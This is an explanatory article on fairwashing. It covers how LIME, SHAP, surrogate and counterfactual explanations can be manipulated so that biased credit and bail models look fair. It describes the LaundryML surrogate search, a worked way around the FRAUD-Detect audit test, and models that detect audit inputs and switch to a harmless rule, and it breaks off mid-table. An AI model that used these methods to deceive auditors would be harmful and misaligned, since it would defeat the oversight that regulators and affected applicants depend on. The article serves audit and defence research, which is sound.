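# Manipulated explanations of AI models and fairwashing

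## What does an explanation tell us about a model, and what is fairwashing?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an AI model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. Developers rely on such explanations because many machine-learning models are black boxes, either secret or too complex for a person to follow. A bank whose model decides on loans might use one of these procedures to produce a chart in which gender has a low importance score, then show the chart to a regulator as evidence that the model does not discriminate. Fairwashing means giving a false impression that a model respects a value such as fairness, for instance through a misleading explanation or answers staged for an auditor. Researchers have studied it under that name since 2019.

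The bank's defence is an inference with three lines:

1. The explanation gives gender a low score.
2. So the model does not use gender.
3. So the regulator can trust the model.

Line 2 does not follow from line 1 if the explanation fails to reflect what the model computes, and most of the known manipulations exploit this step. Line 3 may not follow from line 2 even when the explanation is accurate, because a model that never uses gender can still treat men and women very differently based on other inputs. Line 1 is also less certain than a chart makes it look, since a low score is not zero and depends on the data and settings someone chose.

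### A loan model with two inputs

Suppose the bank's model reads an applicant's income in thousands of pounds and their gender, and computes

score = income + 20 × man,

where "man" is 1 for men and 0 for women. The bank lends to anyone who scores 45 or more. A woman therefore needs an income of £45,000 and a man needs £25,000. Ten people apply, one woman and one man at each of five incomes:

| Income | Woman: score, loan | Man: score, loan |
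| --- | --- | --- |
| £20,000 | 20, no | 40, no |
| £30,000 | 30, no | 50, yes |
| £50,000 | 50, yes | 70, yes |
| £70,000 | 70, yes | 90, yes |
| £80,000 | 80, yes | 100, yes |

Four of the five men and three of the five women get a loan. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, here 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Gender is the sensitive feature, an input that the decision should not depend on. The woman who earns £30,000 asks why the bank turned her down. The man with the same income got a loan, so a good explanation should include gender.

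### The main kinds of explanation

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model that someone offers as an explanation of a complex one. The bank could offer the rule "lend to anyone who earns at least £45,000". This rule agrees with the real model on nine of the ten applicants and has a parity gap of zero. It disagrees only on the man earning £30,000, whose loan is the only decision in the table that reveals the real model's bonus for men.

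A surrogate can also cover just the neighbourhood of a single case. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, works this way. It makes many randomly altered copies of the applicant, runs the black box on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the answers, with more weight on the copies that lie closest to her. In symbols, LIME looks for the model g that minimises

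Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here x is the applicant, z is an altered copy, z′ is a simplified description of that copy, f is the black box and D measures distance. The width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and Ω penalises complexity, for example by counting the features that g uses. The coefficients of the chosen g are the explanation.

If the bank applies LIME to the score and lets g use both features, LIME recovers the true weights, because the score is itself linear. For the yes-or-no decision, the explanation depends on σ. If σ is so small that only copies with incomes within a few thousand pounds of hers count, every woman among them fails and every man succeeds, so LIME attributes the decision entirely to gender. A larger σ brings in richer and poorer copies, and LIME attributes part of the decision to income. Both explanations are correct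 outputs of the method.

LIME has revealed real faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a text classifier that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen test messages. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. It was a spurious feature, which is an input that predicts the label in the training data by accident and fails elsewhere.

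SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its players. Each player's Shapley value is the amount that the player adds on joining the team, averaged over all the orders in which the team could form. In SHAP the features are the players. The worth v(S) of a set of features S is the model's average output when those features keep the applicant's values and the others take values from background data, the reference cases against which SHAP compares her. With two features there are only two orders:

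φ(gender) = ½ [v(gender) − v(none)] + ½ [v(gender, income) − v(income)].

The ten applicants serve as background data, and their average score is 60. Setting everyone's gender to "woman" gives an average of 50, setting everyone's income to £30,000 gives 40, and setting both gives her own score of 30. Gender's contribution is therefore ½(50 − 60) + ½(30 − 40) = −10, and the same calculation gives −20 for income. The two add up to −30, which is her score minus the average. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. For a linear model with independent features, each contribution simplifies to weight × (value − average), which again gives 20 × (0 − 0.5) = −10 for gender.

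To describe the whole model, analysts typically take the mean absolute SHAP value of each feature, as *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes. Over the ten applicants, the mean is 20 for income and 10 for gender, so gender's bar on the bank's chart would be half as long as income's. If the applicants' incomes were more spread out, the income bar would grow and gender would look even smaller by comparison, although the bonus for men would still be 20 points.

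Gradient explanations score each input by how much the output changes when that input changes very slightly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman computed the gradient of an image classifier's class score with respect to the input image, which takes a single backward pass through the network, and drew the result as a "saliency map". According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a bright pixel on such a map is one where a small change would most change the prediction. In the loan model, the gradient of the score is 1 for income and 20 for gender. If we record income in units of £100,000 instead, its gradient becomes 100, five times that of gender, though no applicant's result has changed. The yes-or-no decision has a gradient of zero for income almost everywhere, because a tiny raise almost never moves an applicant across the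 threshold.

LIME, SHAP and gradients are all feature attributions, which score each input for its part in a prediction. A counterfactual explanation instead states what would have to differ for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as something a refused applicant could act on without learning how the model works. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that an income of £30,000 led to the refusal and that £45,000 would have brought the loan. That statement is true of the woman in the table, but she would also have got the loan on her present income if she had been a man. Wachter and colleagues point out that several counterfactuals can hold at once, so a bank could mention only income without telling her anything false. They prefer counterfactuals that change as little as possible,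 but they leave open how to measure the size of a change.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity is the share of cases on which an explanation's predictions match the model's. The income-only rule has a fidelity of 0.9 on the ten applicants. A second surrogate, which adds 10 points for men where the real model adds 20, also has a fidelity of 0.9, because it refuses the man on £30,000 and agrees with the real model on the other nine applicants. The two surrogates make identical decisions on all ten people, so fidelity on these applicants cannot distinguish the surrogate that discloses that the bank favours men from the one that conceals it.

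Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They treat fidelity as one of several partial tests of faithfulness. This test assumes that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, and the pair of surrogates above shows how much depends on that assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement cannot determine whether an explanation is faithful, since a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, where the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful.

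They would rather grade methods by their faithfulness on particular tasks or kinds of input than ask for perfect faithfulness, since any explanation simplifies and so loses information. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, go further and argue that a complicated black box generally has no unique "true internal reason" for a decision. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reach a similar view mathematically, because every attribution method depends on choices such as what it means for a feature to be absent. SHAP commonly handles absent features in one of two ways. One draws the missing values from the background data regardless of the known values, and the other draws only values that tend to occur with the known ones. The two agree in general only when the features are independent,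 as they are in the loan table, where men and women have the same incomes.

An explanation can be misleading even if no single explanation is correct. There may be no unique answer to how many points an explanation should assign to gender for a refusal. But we can check whether switching the applicant's gender while keeping her income the same changes the decision, and for the woman on £30,000 it does. The claim "the model does not use gender" is therefore false for this bank's model under every attribution method.

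### Using gender and producing unequal outcomes

Anti-discrimination law in areas such as lending recognises two kinds of harm. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) describes disparate treatment as using demographic information, or proxies for it, to make decisions, and disparate impact as different rates of adverse outcomes between groups. A model can show either one without the other, and an importance score for gender is relevant only to disparate treatment.

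Leaving gender out of the data does little by itself. Sharma notes that ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can carry the same information. Dwork and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, called this "redundant encoding". They gave the example of a social-media profile, where deleting the field for sex hardly hides what years of online activity reveal. Datta and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, describe a bank that deletes gender from its loan data but keeps relationship status, whose possible values include "husband" and "wife".

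In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) started with a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They retrained it until its output no longer depended on sex as an input. The importance score for sex correctly fell to zero. Yet the old and new models agreed on more than 98% of the test cases, and the demographic parity gap only fell from 0.193 to 0.184. The retrained model had shifted its weight to marital status and relationship. In this case, the bank's lines 1 and 2 would both be true, but the regulator would see nearly the same decisions as before.

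A zero attribution for a sensitive feature does not prove that a model's outcomes are independent of that feature. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the sensitive feature is the square of another feature, X, and the model's output is a constant plus a multiple of X. The model gives the sensitive feature no weight, so that feature's Shapley value is zero for everyone. But anyone who knows the sensitive feature also knows X except for its sign, and can therefore narrow the output to two possible values.

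A model with a smaller parity gap can also give sex a higher score. When Begley and colleagues corrected their census model to reduce the gap, the corrected model used sex and relationship to offset the effects of marital status and the other inputs. A regulator who checked only whether sex had a low score would have preferred the model with the larger gap. Begley and colleagues propose dividing the gap itself among the features, so that the shares must add up to the whole gap. A developer can still shift part of the gap from sex to marital status, but can't reduce the total without reducing the gap. A regulator who has the bank's decisions and the applicants' genders can compute the gap directly, without an explanation.

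### Where the term fairwashing comes from

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, defined fairwashing as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". European data-protection law seemed to require explanations of automated decisions without saying precisely what made one valid, and they thought dishonest companies could exploit this. In their scenario, a company that expects an audit keeps its unfair black-box model, searches for a readable surrogate that imitates it closely while looking fairer, and shows the surrogate to the auditor. They call the search "rationalization" and wrote an algorithm for it, LaundryML, which can produce a surrogate for the whole model or for the decision about one person.

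In their terms, a rationalization is fairwashing when the surrogate has high fidelity and is significantly less unfair than the black box. The income-only rule fits this definition, with a fidelity of 0.9 and a gap of 0, compared with the black box's 0.2. But they set no numerical cut-off for either quantity, and any imperfect surrogate will differ from its model somewhere, so a smaller gap does not prove bad intent.

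Later authors also apply the term "fairwashing" to explanations other than surrogates. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats selectively choosing counterfactuals as a way of fairwashing, which would cover a bank that mentions income but not gender. This harms the refused applicant, who never learns that she had grounds to contest the decision.

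### Who controls what

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as an engineer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank answering an applicant who might sue. The engineer wants the most informative explanation available and benefits from comparing several. The bank has the opposite interest, and every choice the explanation procedure leaves open becomes a chance to steer the result, though no single party makes all of these choices.

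| What someone can change | Who usually can | In the loan example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model or its training data | The developer | If every man is listed as "husband", the model can read that in place of gender. Decisions stay the same and gender's SHAP score is zero. |
| The explanation method and its settings | Whoever runs the explanation | A larger σ in LIME moves credit from gender to income. |
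| The reference data and the form of the features | Whoever prepares the data for the explanation | With only women in the background data, gender's SHAP score goes from −10 to 0. |
| The input | Whoever submits the case | There is little room here, because a false income or gender is easy to notice. |
| The choice of which explanation to show | Whoever answers the applicant | The bank reports the counterfactual about income and leaves out the one about gender. |

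Much of the technical literature concerns attacks on data and models. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, sort the published attacks by whether they change the data, the model or both. The firm that supplies explanations may not own the model, so Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, examine how someone who can change neither could still manipulate explanations. They find that a lot of manipulation is still possible. For one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset, they compared the explanations from several counterfactual algorithms. One algorithm changed only the bank-account entry, another only the entry for other investments, and a third all fourteen entries, including sex. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a German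 credit dataset with 20 features.

The form of the features is easy to overlook because data analysts routinely regroup columns. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) took one person from US census data for whom SHAP ranked age as the most important feature. They sorted ages into 12 equal ranges for the explanation, without changing the model. Age dropped to fifth place, and its weight fell from 0.99 to 0.37.

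An explanation can mislead by accident or by design. In an accidental failure, the cause is a limit of the method or a misreading. In a deliberate failure, someone arranges the model, the data or the explanation so that the audience will draw a false conclusion. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) describes a grey area between them, where a provider knows of a method's weakness and ignores it or quietly takes advantage of it. An analyst who tries three groupings of age and keeps the one with the shortest bar on the chart could be anywhere on that scale, and the chart would look the same in each case.

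A regulator can take some of these choices away from the bank by running the explanation itself. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) assumes this arrangement, in which the developer gives customers and regulators black-box access to the model and they apply LIME or SHAP themselves. But the developer still controls the model, and Slack and colleagues built models that decide by race alone and pass the check.

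## Can a fair-looking rule list stand in for an unfair model?

A dishonest bank has to tamper with its model to fool a regulator who runs the explanation. If the bank writes the explanation itself, it can leave the model unchanged and use LaundryML, an algorithm Aïvodji and colleagues published in 2019, to find a surrogate that looks fairer than the model. How much unfairness the surrogate can hide depends on how closely it has to agree with the model, and can be partly worked out with simple arithmetic.

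### How LaundryML works

LaundryML produces rule lists. A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules with a default at the end, and the first rule that fits a case decides it. An accurate rule list for the loan model with the 20-point bonus for men would be: if income is at least £45,000, lend; otherwise, if the applicant is a man earning at least £25,000, lend; otherwise refuse. Anyone who reads this list can see that men get an advantage. LaundryML finds lists that hide the advantage, in four steps:

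1. The company runs its black box on the cases of the people who complained (the "suing group") and records the decisions. The rule list has to reproduce these decisions.
2. A search algorithm called CORELS finds the rule list with the lowest value of (1 − β) · error + β · unfairness + λ · length. Error is the share of cases on which the list disagrees with the black box, unfairness is the list's own demographic parity gap on those cases, and length is the number of rules.
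3. LaundryML bans one of the conditions that the best list uses and searches again, which gives a different list. It repeats this until it has 50 candidates.
4. The company picks the candidate that suits it best.

The weight β sets how much fidelity the company will give up for a smaller gap. For the ten loan applicants, with λ = 0.005, the accurate list has no errors, a gap of 0.2 and two rules, so its total is 0.2β + 0.01. The income-only list (lend at £45,000 or more) has an error of 0.1, no gap and one rule, so its total is 0.1(1 − β) + 0.005. A lower total is better, so the accurate list is preferred at β = 0 (0.010 against 0.105) and the income-only list at β = 0.5 (0.055 against 0.110). The preference switches at a β of about 0.32.

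### The 2019 results

Aïvodji and colleagues tested LaundryML on two datasets. For Adult Income, which comes from the 1994 US census, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For the ProPublica dataset, which later papers call COMPAS and which holds records of offenders in Florida, it is to predict who will reoffend within two years. The sensitive features were gender and race. Both black boxes were random forests, which combine many decision trees.

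They ran the search with six values of β and two of λ, which gave up to 600 candidate lists per dataset. They chose the list with the highest fidelity among those with at most half the black box's gap. On Adult Income, the gap was 0.13 for the black box and 0.058 for the chosen list, which had a fidelity of 0.908. On ProPublica, the gap was 0.17 for the black box and 0.080 for the chosen list, which had a fidelity of 0.748.

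They also ran FairML, a tool that ranks a model's inputs by influence, on the black boxes and the chosen rule lists. Gender dropped from second place in the black box to last in the rule list on Adult Income, and race dropped from fifth to thirteenth on ProPublica. An auditor who applied such a tool to the rule list instead of the black box would have found little cause for concern.

The ProPublica list is a much weaker cover story. It contradicts the black box in one case in four, so anyone who compared it with a handful of real decisions would notice. The Adult Income list contradicts it in about one case in eleven, which an auditor might well attribute to simplification.

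Individual complaints are easier for the company to answer, because the explanation only has to agree with the black box about one person. For each complainant, LaundryML searches for rule lists that fit her neighbourhood, meaning the 10% of the suing group most similar to her. Among the lists that agree with the black box about her, the company can show her the one with the smallest gap in that neighbourhood. The experiment covered 2,634 women in Adult Income whom the black box had rejected and whose neighbourhoods had a gap above 0.05. At β = 0.1, LaundryML found a list that agreed with the black box's decision for 92.9% of them. At β = 0.9, it found one for every woman, each with a measured gap of zero. For all 285 Black defendants in the ProPublica test, it found a list that agreed with the black box about the defendant and had at most half its unfairness.

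The 100% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a list that refuses everyone also matches every refusal and has no gap. If the black box refused 80% of a woman's neighbours, this empty list would have a total of only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 at β = 0.9. Still, it follows that a single explanation for a single decision constrains the company very little. The lists for different people don't have to be consistent with each other, and a complainant would discover an inconsistency only if she compared her list with someone else's.

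### The least disagreement that can hide a gap

A surrogate can only show a smaller gap than the black box by disagreeing with it on some cases. The minimum amount of disagreement is easy to work out. Let r be the black box's approval rate for a group, s the surrogate's approval rate, and d the share of the group on whom the two disagree, with subscripts for men and women. If δ is the reduction in the gap, then

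δ = (r_men − r_women) − (s_men − s_women) = (r_men − s_men) + (s_women − r_women).

So the change in the gap equals the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups, as Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove in general form. A group's approval rate can't move by more than the share of its members whose decision changes. That gives δ ≤ d_men + d_women. The overall disagreement weights each group's d by its share of the cases, so if p is the smaller group's share,

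overall disagreement ≥ p · (d_men + d_women) ≥ p · δ.

In the loan example, δ is 0.2 and p is 0.5, so a rule list that hides the gap must disagree with the model on at least 10% of cases. The income-only rule disagrees on exactly 10%.

For Adult Income, δ is 0.13 − 0.058 = 0.072. The smaller group can't make up more than half of the cases, so the minimum disagreement is at most 0.5 × 0.072 = 3.6%. If women made up a third of the cases, it would be 2.4%.

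| Dataset | Black box's gap | Chosen list's gap | Minimum disagreement if the groups are equal in size | Actual disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| ProPublica | 0.17 | 0.080 | 4.5% | 25.2% |

Both lists disagreed with the black box far more often than necessary. Much of the extra disagreement probably comes from reducing a random forest to a few readable rules, which an honest company would also have to do.

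By the same inequality, a surrogate could hide a gap of at most (1 − fidelity) / p. With a fidelity of 0.95 and equal groups, that is 0.10. If the smaller group makes up 10% of the cases, it is 0.50, because the surrogate could be wrong about half of that group and still have a fidelity of 0.95. A high average fidelity therefore gives smaller groups less protection. For the Adult Income list, assuming equal groups, an auditor who knew only the list's gap and fidelity could conclude that the black box's gap was at most 0.058 + 0.092 / 0.5, or about 0.24.

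### Perfect fidelity and the choice of features

A surrogate with perfect fidelity has the same gap as the black box, since δ has to be zero, but it can still conceal which features the black box uses. Theorem 3.1 of *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) proves this with a small example in which two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal. Users accept a model's use of x₁ but object to its use of x₂. The black box predicts yes when x₂ is at least zero, and the explanation predicts yes when x₁ is at least zero.

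The black box and the explanation have the same output in every case that can occur, so fidelity is perfect, yet the explanation uses only the acceptable feature. Only an artificial case would distinguish them, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = −1, where the black box outputs no and the explanation outputs yes. Fidelity measured on real data never includes such a case. The entry "husband", which could replace gender in the bank's model, could also replace it in a surrogate.

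Real features rarely match perfectly, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a version that allows for some error. It adds up three quantities:

- the error of the best unrestricted explanation of the black box;
- twice the disagreement between the black box and the best model that avoids the forbidden features;
- the extra error from requiring an acceptable-looking explanation of that second model.

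An acceptable-looking explanation of the objectionable black box exists if the sum is within the error that users will tolerate. Suppose the first quantity is 2%, the disagreement is 3% and the extra error is zero. The sum is 8%, so users who accept 10% error can be misled.

As an example, they built a bail model that uses race and gender, and then wrote several explanations of it. One explanation left out race and gender and featured the defendant's criminal history instead. Its fidelity was 98.2%, only slightly below the 98.9% of an explanation that included race and gender. Law students who saw the explanation without race and gender were much more willing to trust the model.

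These two kinds of concealment require different checks. A surrogate that hides a gap in outcomes loses fidelity at a rate set by the inequality above. It can hide the use of a feature without losing any fidelity if other features carry the same information, but the gap then remains in the surrogate's own decisions, so an auditor who computes approval rates by group will still find it.

### New cases and new models

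LaundryML fits its list to one set of complainants, so testing the list on other people might reveal the manipulation. In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues noticed that fidelity was slightly lower on new cases. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested this idea much more widely, with four datasets, four types of black box, four measures of fairness and three types of surrogate. They set a ceiling on the surrogate's unfairness and found the surrogate with the best fit below it, rather than listing candidates. They repeated this for 300 ceilings to trace the whole trade-off between fidelity and unfairness.

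Logistic regression surrogates (weighted sums of the features) with at most half of the black box's unfairness had fidelities above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on bank marketing data, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on credit-card default data. Surrogates with no limit on unfairness had only slightly higher fidelity. Halving the unfairness was easy on the default data because the black boxes had parity gaps of only 0.02 to 0.03, and a surrogate can halve a gap of 0.03 by disagreeing with the black box on less than 1% of cases. It was harder on COMPAS, where the gaps were 0.24 to 0.28.

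The surrogates achieved similar combinations of fidelity and unfairness on people outside the suing group. A second group of complainants would therefore expose only the minority of manipulated surrogates whose fidelity drops sharply. This is to be expected, because a surrogate is a model trained under a fairness constraint, and such models often generalise.

Aïvodji and colleagues also tested whether a mismatch would expose an old explanation after the company updated its model. They fitted a surrogate to one black box and compared it with the other three. On Adult Income, a surrogate with 95% fidelity to a neural network had 93% to 95% fidelity to the others. The surrogate had to keep the difference between the groups' false-positive rates to 0.05, but the neural network's own difference was only 0.06, so this example had very little unfairness to hide. Across the other combinations, the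 transfer worked in many cases and failed in some.

The successes occur because a surrogate that closely matches the old model must also closely match a new model similar to the old one. If the surrogate disagrees with the old model on 5% of cases, and the new model disagrees with the old one on 4%, the surrogate can disagree with the new model on at most 9%. The more alike the two models are, the less an update can reveal about a surrogate, whether or not it was manipulated.

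Since changes in fidelity are a poor sign of fairwashing, Aïvodji and colleagues proposed measuring how much room a company has to fairwash. For a given fidelity, they searched for the lowest and highest unfairness that any surrogate of the same type could have. If even the lowest value is close to the black box's unfairness, no such surrogate can make the black box look much fairer than it is. The range was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS, which matches the earlier finding that Adult Income is easier to fairwash.

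A Rashomon set is the set of models that perform almost equally well on a task. The 2021 search explores it through a smooth approximation of the error, which can miss some models. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, removed the approximation and computed the exact extremes for two kinds of readable model. They measured accuracy on the true outcomes rather than fidelity to a black box, but an auditor could in principle replace those outcomes with the black box's decisions.

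On credit-card default data, they looked at scoring systems (short lists of whole-number weights) whose accuracy was very close to the best possible. At one extreme, these systems predicted default more often for women by 16 percentage points, and at the other, more often for men by 6 points. For decision diagrams, a more flexible type of model, the gaps were 28 and 19 points.

Requiring a simpler model narrowed the range. On COMPAS, with a looser accuracy requirement and only five weights allowed, every scoring system rated African-Americans as riskier, by at least 18.7 points on average across the data splits. A regulator who insists on a very short surrogate may therefore give a company less choice, but the surrogate may be too crude to describe the model well. These exact searches also take a lot of computation, and Langlade and colleagues trained on samples of 500 people.

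### Comparing errors between groups

Another way to look for fairwashing is to compare the surrogate's errors across groups. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test for this, called FRAUD-Detect. The auditor collects the complainants' data and the decisions they received, runs the company's surrogate on the same people, and computes two rates for each group. T is the surrogate's approval rate among people the black box approved, and F is its approval rate among people the black box refused.

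If both rates are the same for men and women, the surrogate's gap is

surrogate's gap = (T − F) × black box's gap.

With T = 0.95 and F = 0.05, a black-box gap of 0.13 becomes 0.117 in the surrogate. So a surrogate with evenly spread errors always understates the gap a little, even if the company is honest. Shamsabadi and colleagues call this the irreducible part of fairwashing and conclude that nobody can eliminate it while the black box is unfair. This conclusion depends on the errors being even, because an imperfect surrogate whose errors differ between the groups can match or exceed the black box's gap.

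A cheat can shrink the gap further by making the errors uneven, for example by approving women whom the black box refused or refusing men whom it approved. FRAUD-Detect measures this unevenness by listing T, F, 1 − F and 1 − T for each group and computing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two lists, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence is zero if the lists are identical. If it exceeds a threshold, the auditor treats the surrogate as fairwashed.

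The income-only loan rule matches the bank's decisions for all five women, so their T is 1 and their F is 0. For men, T is 0.75, because the rule refuses one of the four men whom the bank approved. The divergence from women to men is ln(1 / 0.75), or about 0.29. In the other direction it is infinite, because the formula divides by the women's zero error rate. With so few people, a single disagreement can decide the test's result.

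In experiments on COMPAS, Adult Income and bank marketing data, the divergence generally rose as the surrogate's gap fell. In one COMPAS case, halving the surrogate's gap quadrupled the divergence. But a working threshold is hard to find. On COMPAS, the average divergence ran from 0.10 to 0.17 at what Shamsabadi and colleagues call 5% fairwashing, and from 0.16 to 0.26 at 50%. On the bank marketing data, the two ranges were nearly the same, 0.03 to 0.05 and 0.03 to 0.06. A threshold that suits COMPAS would miss every typical case of fairwashing on the marketing data.

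They also considered a cheat who knows about the test and searches for the fairest-looking surrogate that still passes. For a COMPAS black box with a gap of 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 let the cheat pass with a surrogate whose gap was zero. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap the cheat could achieve was 0.107. Shamsabadi and colleagues take this as evidence that the detector is robust. But the cheat can still hide half of the gap, and a threshold of 0.1 is so strict that surrogates at the 5% level would, on average, fail the test too.

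The formula for even errors also suggests a way around FRAUD-Detect when approvals are rare. Suppose a bank approves 130 of 500 men and 70 of 500 women, a gap of 0.12. Its surrogate approves 65 of those men and 35 of those women, and nobody else. T is 0.5 and F is 0 in both groups, so the divergence is zero. The surrogate's fidelity is 0.9 and its gap is 0.06. The bank would need readable rules that divide people roughly this way, and making its real criteria stricter might come close. An auditor could catch this by comparing overall approval rates, which are 20% for the bank's model and 10% for the surrogate.

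Honest surrogates can also raise false alarms, because their fidelity often differs between groups. Balagopalan and colleagues found such differences in surrogates trained with no attempt to hide anything. On Adult Income, a decision tree that explained a neural network was 3.4 percentage points more faithful to the network's predictions for one sex than for the other. On law-school data with five racial groups, the average difference between groups was 7.4 points. Giving the groups equal weight in training didn't reliably remove these differences.

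A more useful signal in their results is whether the errors push the groups' approval rates in different directions. For the same Adult Income tree, the average signed error differed by only 0.5 points between the sexes. Across all their whole-model surrogates on that dataset, the difference was at most 1.1 points. This difference equals the amount by which a surrogate misstates the gap in approval rates. LaundryML's list moved the gap by 7.2 points. The two experiments used different models and different types of surrogate, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the size of the shift can be some evidence of intent. A few honestly built surrogates on the law-school data had differences of nearly 5 points, so no single cut-off would work everywhere.

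Opinion on detection had not changed much by January 2026. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* describes large differences in fidelity between groups as a possible sign of fairwashing. It also notes that an imperfect surrogate will always show some difference, and repeats that fairwashing can't be ruled out in general.

FRAUD-Detect requires the black box's real decisions and each person's group, and an auditor who has these can already compute the black box's gap directly. The test can add evidence about whether the bank's explanation was honest. For either check, the auditor must be sure that the bank really made those decisions.

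## How can a model that decides by race pass a LIME or SHAP check?

When a regulator runs LIME or SHAP on a bank's model, the model receives inputs that no applicant submitted. LIME uses altered copies of the applicant's data, and SHAP mixes the applicant's data with other people's. If the bank can tell these inputs from real applications, it can apply a harmless rule to them and keep discriminating by race in its real decisions. Slack and colleagues built models that do this in 2020. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares the trick to the diesel scandal, in which engine software cut emissions only during official tests.

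### How the switch works

The model has three parts:

- The biased rule decides real cases. For COMPAS, it labels every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk.
- The harmless rule answers artificial inputs. It uses only a decoy, which is a feature unrelated to race.
- The detector classifies each input as real or artificial, and this determines which rule applies.

To build the detector, the developer alters copies of real records the way LIME or SHAP would, labels the originals "real" and the copies "artificial", and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Slack and colleagues used an ordinary random forest with 100 trees. The developer needs to know only roughly how the explanation method alters records, not when the check will happen or whom it will concern.

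LIME's copies are easy to spot because LIME adds random noise to each feature separately, so a defendant with three prior convictions might become one with 2.4. Real records fill only a small region of the possible inputs, known as the data manifold, and independent noise usually moves a copy outside it. SHAP's hybrids are harder to spot because each value is plausible by itself, even though the combination may be odd. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja give the example of a hybrid that pairs the size of a large house with a low price.

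### A two-feature example

Suppose a model has two features, race and a decoy, and outputs 1 for high risk. The biased rule outputs 1 if race is 1, and the harmless rule outputs 1 if the decoy is at least 0.5. The defendant has race 1 and decoy 1, written (1, 1), and the background data consist of a single case, (0, 0). SHAP uses the model's outputs for these two inputs and for two hybrids: (1, 0), which keeps only the defendant's race, and (0, 1), which keeps only the decoy. As in the loan example, each feature's score is the amount it adds to the output, averaged over the two possible orders. The table assumes that the detector recognises both hybrids. Its last column is for another defendant, whose decoy is 0.4.

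| Values kept from the defendant | Biased rule alone, defendant (1, 1) | With the switch, defendant (1, 1) | With the switch, defendant (1, 0.4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Decoy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Race's score** | **1** | **0** | **½** |
| **Decoy's score** | **0** | **1** | **½** |

For the defendant (1, 1), the switch lowers race's score from 1 to 0 and raises the decoy's from 0 to 1, although the model still labels this person high-risk because of race. Changing only the defendant's race, a natural test for discrimination, would not reveal the role of race either, because the harmless rule also labels the resulting hybrid (0, 1) high-risk.

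For the defendant (1, 0.4), the biased rule answers 1 and the harmless rule would answer 0. Both hybrids get a 0, so neither feature seems to have any effect by itself. But SHAP scores must add up to the defendant's prediction minus the background's, a difference of 1. The calculation splits this difference equally between the two features, which puts race back in first place, tied with the other feature.

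Race is less exposed when the model has more features. Let B be the biased rule's answer for the defendant minus its answer for the background case, and let H be the same difference for the harmless rule. If there are n features and the detector makes no mistakes, Shapley's formula gives

race's score = (B − H) / n, decoy's score = B / n + (1 − 1/n) · H.

Every feature that neither rule uses gets the same score as race. With ten features, B = 1 and H = 0, each feature scores 0.1. So the requirement about the sum can bring race back into the explanation, but race will rank above the unused features only if the detector also misses some hybrids.

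### What the attack achieved

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets. COMPAS covered 6,172 defendants. Communities and Crime covered 1,994 US communities, where the model predicted whether violent crime was above the median and the sensitive feature was the white share of the population. German Credit covered 1,000 loan applicants, and its biased rule used gender. The decoy for German Credit was a real feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income. For the other two datasets, it was a random column they added. They also tried two random decoys at once, with a harmless rule that returned 1 if exactly one of the decoys was 1.

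| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
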